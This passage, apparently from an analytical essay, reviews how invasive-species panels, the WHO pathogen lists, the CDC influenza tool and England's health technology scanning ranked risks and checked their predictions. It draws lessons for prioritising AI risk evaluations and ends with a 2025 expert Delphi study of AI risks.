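The evidence for nest destruction itself is stronger, although the number of nests has grown. *Yellow-legged Hornet monitoring and eradication in the UK* (2025), from the government's Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA), reports one or two sightings and nest finds a year from 2016 to 2022, followed by 72 nests in 2023. The Scottish Government's *Bee Health Improvement Partnership (BHIP) Annual Report 2025* says that inspectors destroyed all 161 nests confirmed in 2025, more than the 109 found in all previous years combined. Inspectors had found 16 nests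 by 23 July 2026, and BALI's *Landscapers urged to look out for yellow-legged hornets* (2026), a notice from a landscaping trade body, describes the year's sightings as broadly in line with the same stage of 2025.

It is becoming harder to say whether the hornet has established itself in Britain. Three queens trapped in Sussex in May 2024 were the offspring of a nest that inspectors had destroyed there the previous November. In *New evidence Asian hornets overwintering in UK* (2024), the environment ministry, Defra, accepted this as the first evidence that hornets had survived a British winter, but not as strong evidence of an established population. In September 2026, APHA's *Every sighting matters!* (2026) still attributed many of the nests to repeated introductions, citing genetic analysis. Modelling by government researchers also suggests that eradication becomes much less likely once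 there are more nests than inspectors can trace.

The hornet is a correct prediction if success means arrival, but so far a false alarm if success means establishment. It might well have spread across southern England if inspectors had left the nests alone. The biodiversity scanners defend their own false alarms in a similar way, but outsiders can follow each step of the response to the hornet through dated sightings, destroyed nests and genetic tests.

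A comparison with a place that did nothing would be more convincing still. Jersey, which lies much closer to France, had found about 690 nests by September 2026, and the official in charge said the island was "losing the war" (Jeune, 2026, *Jersey "losing the war" against Asian hornets*). But Jersey has been fighting the hornet too, and more hornets have reached it from the French coast. The contrast shows how badly things can go, but we can't use it to work out how much Britain's efforts achieved.

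Nest counts are also an awkward measure of success, because they rise both when inspectors search better and when hornets multiply. In *Securing the future for UK pollinators*, Saccone (2026) reports that a cross-party group of British parliamentarians wants officials to judge success mainly by whether native pollinators are recovering. Pollinator recovery is closer to what people care about, but many other things affect pollinators, so a recovery would be hard to trace to the scan.

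### The repeat scans of 2019 and 2025

British experts repeated the scan in December 2019 and again in March 2025. The 2025 panel kept the five groups, the three scores and the two-day workshop, and unanimously agreed on 145 species in three bands: 1 to 20, 21 to 50 and 51 to 145. The panel also scored effects on human health and the economy, and recorded how confident the experts were in each total score. The 2013 experts had discussed their uncertainty but did not score it separately.

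The panel started from the earlier British long lists and a 2024 European list, then added and removed species. Unlike the annual biodiversity scan, this scan has no rule against familiar threats, so a species can stay on the list while it remains a danger. Experts removed the white river crayfish because it had established a wild population. They lowered the American bullfrog's arrival score from 5 to 4 after the European Union banned its sale and closed off the pet trade as a route. The bullfrog now ranks below the top 20. An AI scan could treat known risks in the same way.

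The 2025 participants also wanted someone to find out why earlier panels had overlooked species that later arrived, such as the blood cockle, a shellfish. Peyton and colleagues recommend a new scan every five years and call the method affordable because organisers pay little more than travel and subsistence. That cost excludes the experts' unpaid time, which the organisers of a similar scan for 13 British overseas territories valued at almost £1 million.

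## How the WHO and the US CDC rank pathogens

The World Health Organization (WHO) ranks diseases to decide which ones most need research before the next outbreak. This decision is closer to choosing what to evaluate in AI than the British panel's question of which species would arrive and do harm. The WHO's programme, the R&D Blueprint, began in 2015 at the request of member states. It covers severe diseases that could cause an international emergency and have few or no vaccines, treatments or tests. It excludes dangerous diseases if other organisations already run large efforts against them.

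Experts compiled an interim list at an informal meeting in December 2015. WHO then spent a year developing a method that later panels could repeat, and a committee first used it in January 2017.

### Eighteen diseases cut to thirteen

The 2017 committee had 24 experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas, including virologists, clinicians, animal health specialists and people from the security sector. They started with 18 diseases. Eight came from the 2015 list, and the committee soon agreed to send them straight to detailed scoring. The other ten had to pass a screening first.

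For this, the experts scored each disease from 0 to 1,000, on a scale that WHO adapted from the annual biodiversity scan. Si Mehand and colleagues write that 1,000 meant a perfect fit with the programme, while 0 meant that the disease had no epidemic potential or that effective countermeasures were already on the market. After discussing the results, the committee added five of the ten diseases to the short list, bringing it to 13.

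Unlike the conservationists' scale, WHO's doesn't penalise a disease for being famous, which suits the choice of AI evaluations better.

### Comparing diseases in pairs

The experts then compared the 13 diseases on a set of criteria, such as how easily each spreads between people. They placed the diseases on a sliding scale from 0 to 10, where only the gaps between scores mattered, so scores of 3 and 5 had the same effect as 7 and 9. Si Mehand and colleagues explain that an absolute scale needs broadly accepted standards, which don't exist for diseases that scientists barely understand.

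WHO turned these answers into pairwise comparisons using Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process. In the invented example below, two experts compare three diseases on two criteria. A 4 means the first disease spreads four times as easily as the second, or is four times as severe.

| Comparison | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread: A against B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Spread: B against C | 8 | 2 | 4 |
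| Spread: A against C | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Severity: B against A | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Severity: C against B | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Severity: C against A | 4 | 9 | 6 |

The geometric average of two numbers is the square root of their product. It suits ratios because it gives consistent answers whichever disease is compared with the other. Suppose one expert thinks disease A spreads four times as easily as disease B, and another thinks it spreads a quarter as easily. The ordinary average of 4 and ¼ is about 2.1 whichever disease comes first, so each would appear to spread about twice as easily as the other. The geometric average is 1, so the two diseases would appear to spread equally easily.

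On spread, the averages put A, B and C in the ratio 8 to 4 to 1. Dividing by the total of 13 gives scores of 0.62, 0.31 and 0.08. On severity, the ratio is 1 to 2 to 6, which gives scores of 0.11, 0.22 and 0.67. Real judgements are rarely this consistent, so the method usually has to calculate the scores that fit them best. The last step is to multiply each score by its criterion's weight and add up the results.

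| Disease | Spread | Severity | Total (weights 60% and 40%) | Total (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

A comes first if spread counts for more than severity, but C overtakes it if the two count equally. An agency with results like these would need a good reason for its weights. WHO had one group of experts define the criteria and another weight them, before the 2017 committee scored any diseases. This makes it harder to adjust the weights in favour of a particular disease.

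C scores well in both totals although it hardly spreads, because a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. Si Mehand and colleagues cite earlier work that found methods that allow this better suited to public health. The British invasive species panel multiplied its scores instead of adding them. Multiplying the scores here would put A and B in a tie for first and C last.

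Averaging also hides disagreement. Expert 1 thinks B and C are equally severe and Expert 2 thinks C is nine times as severe, but only the combined value of 3 enters the calculation. WHO therefore also calculated ordinary averages with their standard deviations, and worked out how much uncertainty the experts' disagreements added to each disease's total.

### Where the scores stopped helping

Six diseases ranked clearly above the rest: Ebola, Marburg, Zika, Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever and two coronavirus diseases, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) and severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). Lassa fever, Nipah and Rift Valley fever formed a middle tier. The bottom tier included plague, hantavirus infection, South American haemorrhagic fevers and severe fever with thrombocytopenia syndrome, a tick-borne disease.

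The committee quickly accepted the top six. But the ranges for the two lower tiers overlapped too much for the scores to separate them, so the experts discussed the remaining seven in another Delphi round. They kept the middle tier and the tick-borne fever, and dropped plague and hantavirus. The South American fevers were included with Lassa under a broader heading.

WHO also tested how much the ranking depended on the weights. Analysts removed one criterion at a time, raised each weight by 20%, doubled individual weights and tried the weights from a similar exercise in Kenya. With the Kenyan weights, only Lassa and Rift Valley fever changed places. Every test produced the same three tiers, as did a separate tool designed for ranking vaccines.

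These tests are good evidence that the list didn't depend on small changes in the arithmetic. But every test used answers from the same 24 people, so if they shared a mistaken view of a disease, it would affect all the results.

The availability of medical countermeasures had a high weight, yet removing it made no notable difference to the ranking, probably because every disease on the short list had few countermeasures and so scored about the same on it. In 2018 WHO moved this criterion to the screening stage. An AI panel could make the same mistake if it screened out the risks that somebody has already tested, then gave a large weight to "nobody has tested this risk" when ranking the rest.

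### Diseases with recent outbreaks

During the 2017 meeting, participants noticed that the diseases with the most support had all caused recent major outbreaks. Si Mehand and colleagues treat this as recall bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what comes easily to mind. They suggest briefing the experts on the bias before they score and having someone review every candidate independently of recent events. They also mention a possible statistical correction that would count against diseases that caused recent emergencies.

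I would hesitate over such a correction, because a recent outbreak is also real evidence.

In Britain, a species that had appeared before was more than twice as likely to arrive as one that hadn't. The bias is harmful when a disease has not yet had a major outbreak, because a panel that relies on memory will keep overlooking it.

### The 2018 list and Disease X

In its next review, WHO tried to widen the search by asking more than 90 experts, including nominees of its regional offices, to propose two diseases each. The experts proposed 20 additions and voted for the most relevant, and six of these joined the diseases from the 2017 list. The committee removed four candidates it judged out of scope, such as cholera, which already had a major control programme.

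The experts compared the remaining 11 on 29 factors, grouped under seven criteria. Human-to-human transmission had the largest weight, 23.87%, followed by severity with 16.25%. These weights are given to a hundredth of a percent, which is far more precise than the results could support. The ranges overlapped again and the committee could not agree on a ranked order, so WHO published the list without one (Si Mehand, Al-Shorbaji and colleagues, 2018, *The WHO R&D Blueprint*).

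Four diseases scored clearly lower than the rest. The committee quickly agreed to keep one of them, Rift Valley fever, and put the other three in a secondary group that needed more research. Neither the paper nor WHO's *2018 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* (2018) explains why the committee treated Rift Valley fever differently.

The committee also replaced some broad entries with specific diseases. The 2017 list had included "other highly pathogenic coronaviral diseases", with SARS as an example. The only coronavirus diseases on the 2018 list were MERS and SARS. The committee moved other dangerous coronaviruses, one of which caused COVID-19 less than two years later, to the group to watch.

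The last entry on the 2018 list was "Disease X", which stands for a serious international epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to make people ill. Si Mehand and colleagues add that the pathogen may also be a known one that has changed, for example by spreading more easily. WHO included Disease X to encourage research that would be useful against many diseases. It didn't select Disease X through the scoring, because nobody can compare the severity of an unknown disease with that of Lassa fever.

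The entry matched how at least one funder divided its money. *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases* reports that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which finances vaccine development, prioritized both vaccines against named diseases and technology for quickly making a vaccine against an unknown pathogen. CEPI didn't follow WHO's list exactly. Its named diseases included chikungunya, which the 2018 committee had left in the secondary group.

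Christofferson and Cormier (2022), in *Beyond the Unknown*, argue that planning around Disease X is too narrow and overlooks known but neglected diseases. They propose the name "Disease f(x)" to convey that an outbreak depends on many variables, some of which are common to whole groups of pathogens. Their objection is partly met by WHO's definition, which includes known pathogens that change. But that definition is so broad that it is useless as a forecast, because almost any surprising epidemic would fit it. Disease X makes more sense as a reason to hold part of a research budget in reserve, and AI evaluators could do the same.

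### The 2024 redesign

WHO planned annual reviews but didn't publish the next full list until 2024, by which time it had changed the method considerably. WHO's *Pathogens Prioritization* (2024) describes how more than 200 scientists from 54 countries reviewed 1,652 pathogens, beginning in late 2022. They worked in separate groups for 28 viral families and one group for bacteria.

Each group used a version of the Delphi method that ended with at least one meeting to agree on recommendations. The anonymous summaries also showed how many members felt able to answer each question, which is useful when only two or three specialists in a group may know a given virus. An advisory committee reviewed the results for all the families in May 2024.

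The new scheme has three levels of research. WHO wants vaccines, treatments and tests for "priority" pathogens, which experts already expect to threaten public health. It also wants research on "prototype" pathogens, which represent their families. Some of what scientists learn from making a vaccine against a prototype should apply to its relatives, including undiscovered ones. WHO also recommends basic research on every family, even those that seem unlikely to cause a pandemic.

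WHO compares focusing on priority pathogens to looking for lost keys under a streetlamp because that is where the light is. Scientists have studied these pathogens well and have data on their risks. Research on prototype pathogens extends that knowledge a little, but the next pandemic may come from a pathogen that scientists know little about, for instance one from a region with many animal species and little disease surveillance. This streetlight effect is a problem for any panel that scores candidates on existing evidence, because the panel can mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of danger.

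WHO's redesign only partly reduces the focus on pathogens that are already well known. Many prototypes, including the Zaire species of ebolavirus and the dengue virus, are also priority pathogens, so research on them still focuses on familiar pathogens. Covering every family also costs money. WHO rated 11 viral families and the bacterial group as high risk, and a list that long is less useful to someone who can fund only a few projects.

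### Checking the lists against real emergencies

Since the start of 2017, WHO has declared five public health emergencies of international concern, its formal designation for events that threaten to spread across borders. The table compares each with the most recent list at the time.

| Emergency | Declared | Latest list | Was the disease on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in eastern Congo | July 2019 | 2018 | Yes |
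| COVID-19 | January 2020 | 2018 | Close relatives were; Disease X also fits |
| Mpox | July 2022 | 2018 | No |
| Mpox, new variant | August 2024 | 2024 | Yes |
| Ebola caused by Bundibugyo virus | May 2026 | 2024 | Its family was, but not this virus |

Whether WHO's lists anticipated COVID-19 depends heavily on their wording. The 2017 entry for coronaviruses was broad enough to include it, but the narrower 2018 entry included only related diseases. COVID-19 also met the definition of Disease X, because nobody had known that the virus could infect people. WHO's experts deserve credit for treating coronaviruses as a serious threat before the pandemic, but they didn't foresee this particular virus.

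Mpox, then called monkeypox, was a clearer miss. WHO's *2017 Annual review of diseases prioritized under the Research and Development Blueprint* (2017) lists smallpox and monkeypox among the diseases that needed more research but already had programmes, funding or established routes to approval. In 2018 too few experts proposed monkeypox for it to be scored. The committee discussed it anyway and agreed that it needed better surveillance and faster research, which is much the same help that a place on the list was meant to bring. The biodiversity scan lets any panellist argue for an issue that fell short, and a similar rule might have got monkeypox into the scoring.

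WHO added mpox to the list in 2024, before declaring it an international emergency that August. This is weak evidence of foresight because mpox had already caused one such emergency.

The Bundibugyo epidemic is a harder test of the 2024 scheme. The list named the Zaire and Sudan species of ebolavirus as priorities, and Zaire as the family's prototype, but left out Bundibugyo. WHO declared the emergency on 17 May (*Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026) and had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by 17 November (WHO, 2026).

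Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026) reported in August that no approved vaccine or treatment specifically targeted Bundibugyo. Congolese authorities were examining whether Ervebo, the licensed vaccine against the Zaire species, might also protect against Bundibugyo. The health minister said that laboratory studies and observations of vaccinated health workers suggested it might. If trials confirm this, research on the prototype will have helped against a related virus, as the scheme intends. Even if Ervebo fails, the earlier research may have sped up the development of new vaccines. Two vaccines designed for Bundibugyo had entered human trials by August, although it isn't clear how much their development drew on research on Zaire.

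WHO anticipated two of the five emergencies if we count only diseases named on its latest list, and four if we also count close relatives. With so few events, the strict count is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from 5% to 85%, and the broader count with 28% to 99%. These ranges are too narrow because they treat the five emergencies as independent, although two were Ebola and two were mpox.

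Simply listing whatever had recently caused a major outbreak would have worked equally well. That list would have included Ebola, SARS and MERS before 2019, and mpox after 2022. It would have caught the same emergencies as WHO's experts and missed the same one. There is no evidence that the criteria and weights improved on this rule, though five events would hardly be enough to show an improvement.

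Si Mehand and colleagues write that the list doesn't aim to predict the next epidemic, but they say that the 2018 outbreaks of Lassa fever, Ebola, Nipah and other listed diseases demonstrate its relevance. That test is easy to pass, since several of these diseases cause outbreaks regularly. A fairer test would be whether listed diseases got vaccines and treatments sooner than similar diseases that WHO left out. As with the warning about Arctic fishing, counting emergencies would make successful prevention look like a false alarm.

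### The CDC's influenza tool

WHO left severe influenza off its 2017 and 2018 lists because other programmes covered it. One tool for that work is the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed with outside experts. It scores influenza A viruses that circulate in animals but not in people.

The CDC's Influenza Risk Assessment Tool assesses two risks separately. "Emergence" is the risk that a virus will become able to spread from person to person in a sustained way, and "impact" is the risk that it would seriously harm public health if it did. Separating them is sensible because a mild virus that is likely to start spreading calls for different preparations from a deadly one that is unlikely to.

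Experts score each virus from 1 to 10 on ten elements. These cover properties of the virus itself, such as whether it binds well to human cells, as well as people's immunity and how common the virus is in animals. CDC ranks the elements by importance, in a different order for each question, and gives more weight to those near the top.

The table gives a worked example for an invented virus, using CDC's order of importance and a standard formula for turning ranks into weights. With ten elements, the element ranked *i* gets a weight of one tenth of the sum 1/*i* + 1/(*i*+1) + … + 1/10, so the top element gets 29.3% and the bottom one 1%.

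| Element | Score | Emergence weight | Emergence points | Impact weight | Impact points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human infections | 5 | 29.3% | 1.46 | 14.3% | 0.71 |
| Transmission in laboratory animals | 4 | 19.3% | 0.77 | 3.4% | 0.13 |
| Receptor binding | 3 | 14.3% | 0.43 | 6.5% | 0.19 |
| Population immunity | 8 | 11.0% | 0.88 | 19.3% | 1.54 |
| Infections in animals | 7 | 8.5% | 0.59 | 1.0% | 0.07 |
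| Genomic analysis | 5 | 6.5% | 0.32 | 4.8% | 0.24 |
| Similarity to existing vaccines | 4 | 4.8% | 0.19 | 8.5% | 0.34 |
| Global distribution in animals | 8 | 3.4% | 0.27 | 2.1% | 0.17 |
| Disease severity | 7 | 2.1% | 0.15 | 29.3% | 2.05 |
| Antiviral treatment options | 3 | 1.0% | 0.03 | 11.0% | 0.33 |
| Total | | | 5.1 | | 5.8 |

A higher score always means more risk, so the 8 for population immunity means that few people have any protection. The CDC calls scores below 4 low risk and scores of 8 or more high risk, so this virus is a moderate risk on both questions. A virus could rise from 4.0 to 7.9 and still be called moderate, which makes the score more informative than the label.

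Each expert also gives the lowest and highest scores they would accept from a colleague on each element. CDC averages these limits and applies the same weights to give each total a range. The range reflects how much disagreement the experts find reasonable. It is not a confidence interval, and the total is not a probability. CDC says that the tool cannot predict the next pandemic and that the data behind the scores are often scarce or preliminary.

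Nobody can check the emergence scores against many outcomes either, because the last influenza pandemic began in 2009.

### Rescoring one virus at a time

Suppose a laboratory finds that the invented virus spreads through the air between animals, and the experts raise its transmission score from 4 to 8. The emergence total rises from 5.1 to 5.9, and the impact total only from 5.8 to 5.9. Anyone can see which finding changed the totals and by how much, without waiting for a panel to reconsider every other virus.

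WHO's pairwise scores can't be compared from one year to the next because they are shares of a fixed total. Adding a disease to the list lowers the scores of the others, even if nobody has learned anything new about them. CDC's fixed scale avoids this problem, but it only works if different experts mean roughly the same thing by a 6. WHO doubted that they could when the diseases were so varied. It is easier when the experts are only comparing influenza viruses, as CDC's are.

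Frequent rescoring could also have helped WHO between its 2018 and 2024 lists, when its published priorities stayed the same through the COVID-19 pandemic and the first mpox emergency. The Blueprint's method did allow for emergency reviews, and WHO supported research on both diseases after they broke out.

CDC also uses the tool to find gaps in knowledge that new studies should fill, which is its most useful feature for anyone choosing evaluations. If nobody had tested how well the invented virus binds to human cells, and the true score could be anything from 2 to 9, the emergence total could vary by a full point. The same uncertainty about antiviral treatment would change the total by only 0.07. A laboratory worried about emergence should therefore study binding first, if a one-point difference could change a decision such as whether to develop a vaccine.

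Rescoring works only for known threats. The tool can't score an influenza virus that nobody has sampled, and it would have given no warning of COVID-19 because it doesn't cover coronaviruses.

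## England's early-warning system for new health technologies

Pandemics are too rare to test WHO's lists thoroughly. New drugs and devices reach hospitals every year, so scanning for them produces far more predictions to check. England's National Horizon Scanning Centre, at the University of Birmingham, scanned for them on behalf of the National Health Service (NHS), and in 2004 researchers checked its predictions the way doctors check a diagnostic test.

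The NHS wanted early warning of new treatments because they can need money, trained staff or clinics that hospitals don't have. In *'Early warning systems' for identifying new healthcare technologies*, Robert, Stevens and Gabbay (1999) advised the NHS on how to set up a system. They found five earlier attempts that had used formal methods, but none had assessed how well the methods worked. They also described how every scan has to trade early warning against accuracy. Manufacturers give the earliest warning but are a poor guide to whether a product will be adopted. Journals and other agencies are more accurate but may report a product only after hospitals have started using it.

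### From trade news to a briefing

The centre tried to warn the NHS up to three years before a product's launch. Cook (2006), in *Horizon scanning for new & emerging health technologies*, reports that the centre covered drugs in the middle or late stages of human trials. It also covered devices, tests and procedures that were not yet on sale, had been on sale for less than six months, or had spread to less than 10% of their likely users.

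Staff identified candidates through companies, journals, the news media, licensing agencies and clinical experts. They filtered out established products, minor advances and anything unlikely to spread in the NHS. To get priority, a technology had to be innovative for its patients and meet at least one further test, such as a large extra benefit, a large cost, a need to reorganise services, or a risk that hospitals would adopt it too quickly or too slowly. The centre asked outside specialists to help it choose. In February 2006, for example, it sent a list of 17 technologies to four members of an association of diabetes doctors.

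The centre wrote briefings on the technologies it selected, covering the likely launch date, the number of patients, current treatment and the research so far. It sent them to health department officials, to NICE (which advises the NHS on which treatments to fund) and to a public programme that pays for studies of new technologies. A warning therefore usually led to more study, which makes this scan a closer model for choosing evaluations than a scan that leads straight to a ban or an eradication campaign.

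The centre also reviewed the 35 sources its staff routinely scanned. Smith, Cook and Packer (2010), in *Evaluation criteria to assess the value of identification sources for horizon scanning*, scored each source out of 30 on each of eight criteria, for a maximum of 240. The centre dropped seven sources that scored 100 or less. One was the website of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), although Robert and colleagues had singled out FDA licensing applications as particularly important. The scoring method may partly explain this result. Four analysts had separately judged a source's coverage to be at least five times as important as whether it gave contact details, but the totals counted the two equally. The review also did not count how many useful technologies each source had turned up, which would have been the obvious test.

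### Treating the scan as a diagnostic test

*Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) compared the centre's predictions with expert opinion of each technology's impact three to five years later. It treated the predictions as a diagnostic test, with a prediction of significant impact as a positive result and the later expert opinion as the final diagnosis.

| Measure | What it answers | Result | 95% confidence interval |
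|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | Of the technologies that mattered, how many did the centre flag? | 71% | 36% to 92% |
| Specificity | Of those that didn't matter, how many did it dismiss? | 73% | 64% to 80% |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | Of those it flagged, how many mattered? | 14% | 6% to 30% |
| Negative predictive value | Of those it dismissed, how many didn't matter? | 98% | 92% to 99% |

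The counts below are reconstructed. They match all four percentages, and applying a standard formula to them gives the same intervals to within a percentage point. A much larger study with the same percentages would have had narrower intervals.

| | Large impact | No large impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Dismissed | 2 | 82 | 84 |
| Total | 7 | 112 | 119 |

The 71% sensitivity means the centre flagged five technologies out of seven. If it had missed one more, the sensitivity would have been 57%. The interval is so wide that the centre's methods might catch nearly all important technologies in the long run, or only about a third.

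The high negative predictive value is less impressive than it looks because only seven of the 119 technologies mattered. Dismissing all of them would have been right 94% of the time, whereas the centre's calls were right 73% of the time overall. CLIMAS's *Forecast Verification* describes the same problem with the tornado forecasts that Sergeant John Finley of the US Army began issuing in 1884. He reported that between 95.6% and 98.6% were correct, but other scientists pointed out that he could have scored 98.2% by always forecasting "No Tornado".

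The centre's warnings did contain information. A flagged technology was about six times as likely to matter as a dismissed one, 14% against 2.4%.

### Why most of the alarms were false

Six out of seven technologies the centre flagged as important were not, even though it was right about 71% of the important technologies and 73% of the unimportant ones. This happened because there were 16 unimportant technologies for every important one. The centre wrongly flagged 27% of the 112 unimportant technologies, which is 30, and correctly flagged five important ones.

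The same calculation can be done with odds. Before the centre gave its view, the odds that a technology would be important were 7 to 112, or 1 to 16. The centre flagged 71% of important technologies and 27% of unimportant ones, so a flag multiplied the odds by the ratio of those rates, about 2.7. That raised the odds to 1 to 6, a probability of 14%.

The next table applies the centre's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 technologies and changes only the base rate.

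| Base rate | Technologies that matter | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 3 | 265 | 3% |
| 5.9% (as in the study) | 59 | 42 | 17 | 252 | 14% |
| 20% | 200 | 143 | 57 | 214 | 40% |
| 50% | 500 | 357 | 143 | 134 | 73% |

Equally skilled panels could thus have a precision of 3% or 73%, depending on what they were asked to judge. Comparing scans by precision alone would favour the one that started with the most promising candidates. Nobody knows the base rate among the issues that the conservation panel considered, so its five successes in 15 do not show that it judged better than the centre, which had five in 35.

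Precision would also rise if the centre flagged fewer technologies, but this usually means more misses. A second group of experts could review the 35 flagged technologies. If that group was as accurate as the centre and made its mistakes independently, keeping only the technologies that both groups flagged would raise precision to 31% but lower sensitivity to 51%. In practice, experts read the same journals and talk to the same companies, so a second review would probably help less than that.

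### Warnings that change the outcome

Simpson and colleagues considered the centre's accuracy acceptable but gave two caveats. The first is that a warning may reduce the impact it predicts, since one of the system's main purposes is to help control how new technologies spread. As with the warning about Arctic fishing, a briefing that led hospitals to hold back an expensive device could be counted as a false alarm.

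A warning can also increase a technology's impact. When NICE recommends a treatment, the NHS normally has three months to make the funding available. If a briefing gets a drug to NICE sooner and NICE recommends it, more patients will be taking it when the experts judge its impact. The bias could therefore be in either direction, and correcting for it would require knowing what the NHS did after each warning.

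### Opinion as the reference standard

Second, expert opinion is an imperfect standard. Asking experts three to five years later is much better than asking them beforehand, because they can see what hospitals bought. But "impact" has no agreed unit, and a specialist may think a treatment is important because it changed their own clinic.

With so few important technologies, small errors by the experts matter a lot. If they overlooked three technologies that the centre had dismissed but that had a large impact, the centre would have flagged only five of the ten important technologies, and its sensitivity would drop from 71% to 50%. Its specificity would hardly change. An error could also go unnoticed if these experts shared the assumptions of those who had earlier advised the centre.

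More recent checks of other countries' scans haven't solved this. Ng, Ju and colleagues (2025) report in *PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* that 14 of the 20 technologies that Singapore's scanners had assessed in depth belonged to fields on a Canadian agency's list of top trends. That list is the opinion of another group of scanners, and one of the matching fields, AI for diagnostics, is so broad that a match is weak evidence that Singapore's scanners chose the right product.

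Spain used a more concrete standard: whether a technology later received a full assessment, which anyone can verify. Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025) report in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* that 31% of the technologies found through the three main sources had received one, and that the scan had identified all of these three years earlier. But a scan that helps officials choose what to assess will lead to some of the assessments counted as its successes, and the 31% leaves out any assessed technologies that the scan never found.

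### Ten years of drug warnings

The 2004 study could check only technologies on which the centre had made a prediction, so it couldn't count drugs the centre had missed. *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity* (Packer, Fung and Stevens, 2012) tested both how well the centre identified drugs and how well it filtered them. It used the drugs listed in databases kept by the centre's users and foreign partners as a stand-in for those likely to be significant. A drug in those databases but not in the centre's records would count as a miss.

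The databases have an advantage over experts' memories because their entries already exist. But they were not independent of the centre, because its briefings informed NICE's choice of topics and its analysts routinely read what foreign scanners had found. This probably made the centre's record look better than a fully independent list would have.

The Innovation Observatory at Newcastle University took over England's health scanning in 2017. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023) follows 693 drug topics that the Observatory sent to NICE between April 2017 and October 2021. NICE prioritised 94% of them, but this did not always lead to a completed assessment. By November 2021, 70 topics had led to published guidance, 137 had been suspended or terminated, and most of the rest were still under way. Topics were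 stopped mainly because a company had withdrawn its licence application or declined to send NICE evidence. This usually happened after the scanners had reported the drug, so some of these topics may have been good choices at the time.

### When will the drug arrive?

Warnings must be well timed as well as correct. NICE needs at least 245 days for a standard appraisal, so the horizon scanners have to know roughly when a drug will get its licence. They ask the manufacturer, which should have the best information.

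Doos, Ward and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions*, compared the dates that companies had given the Birmingham centre with the actual dates. They studied 123 drugs that European regulators licensed between 2009 and 2013, and counted a prediction as accurate if it was within a month of the actual date. Companies accurately predicted 44% of their application dates and 24% of their licence dates. The difference makes sense because a company largely controls when it applies, while the regulator decides when to approve. Most of the wrong licence dates were too early.

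One month is a strict limit, since a planner could manage with an error of two or three. But when companies predicted a licence date that was too early for a new drug, they were wrong by an average of ten months. The centre aimed to report on new drugs about 20 months before launch, so an error of that size could make a briefing badly out of date.

According to the study's abstract, almost two-thirds of the predictions made within two years of licensing were accurate. But its detailed results show that almost two-thirds of the *accurate* predictions came from that period. Of the 63 licence predictions made within two years, 17 were accurate (27%), compared with nine of the 45 made earlier (20%). That difference could easily be chance. Thirty of the 45 earlier predictions gave too early a date, but there is only weak evidence that waiting makes a company's date much more reliable.

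All 123 drugs eventually got a licence, so the study leaves out every drug that a company expected to launch and then abandoned. A scanner who relied on company forecasts would have faced those failures as well as the wrong dates.

### The price of a false alarm

Whether 30 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm they did compared with the benefit of the five hits. The Australian weather research centre CAWCR notes that deliberately forecasting a rare event too often can be justified when missing it is expensive, as with fog at airports.

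In the 2004 counts, the centre flagged seven technologies for each one that mattered. Following up the 84 technologies it dismissed would have caught only two more, or one for every 42 follow-ups. If every important technology was equally valuable to catch, the centre's cutoff was about right as long as catching one was worth between seven and 42 follow-ups. Below seven, even the flagged technologies weren't worth following up, and above 42, the centre should have dismissed nothing. The same calculation applies to any panel that decides what to test, including one for AI risks.

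Robert and colleagues asked for an estimate of this "payback" in 1999. The accuracy figures don't measure it, because they count a technology that adds a modest expense as one hit, the same as a drug that strains the whole health budget. They also don't measure whether a warning helped, which it can't do if it arrives too late or nobody acts on it.

Six false alarms per hit is probably acceptable if each alarm leads only to a short briefing. It is harder to defend if each alarm starts a NICE appraisal lasting most of a year, especially when the same few specialists carry out every appraisal and a false alarm delays the study of something important. A scan can flag many topics in a quick first look if a second check removes many of the false alarms before the longer work begins.

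## The 2025 Delphi study of 24 AI risks

England's health horizon scanners could compare their predictions with what hospitals later used. Nobody can do this yet for most AI risks, so ranking them depends on expert judgement. In June 2026, Saeri and colleagues, a group led by teams at MIT and the University of Queensland, published a Delphi study of 24 AI risks. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each risk might do by 2030, who was most vulnerable to it and who should deal with it.

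### Three rounds in three months

Saeri and colleagues emailed specialists from their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached people through professional networks and accepted volunteers. Experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Of the 826 people invited by email or through nominations, 163 (20%) completed the survey, so about 110 of the panel probably volunteered or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried about AI than other experts.

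About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Nine members worked at frontier AI companies and 12 worked in government. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

The experts first answered in September 2025. In October and November they saw the group's answers and one another's anonymous comments, along with AI-written summaries, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 58 (21%) dropped out before finishing all three rounds. If the least worried experts were the most likely to leave, the final averages would be too high.

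Saeri and colleagues do not report how much the answers changed between rounds, so it is hard to tell what the second and third rounds added. The survey form also filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically, which saved time but may have encouraged experts to leave them unchanged.

### Five levels of harm

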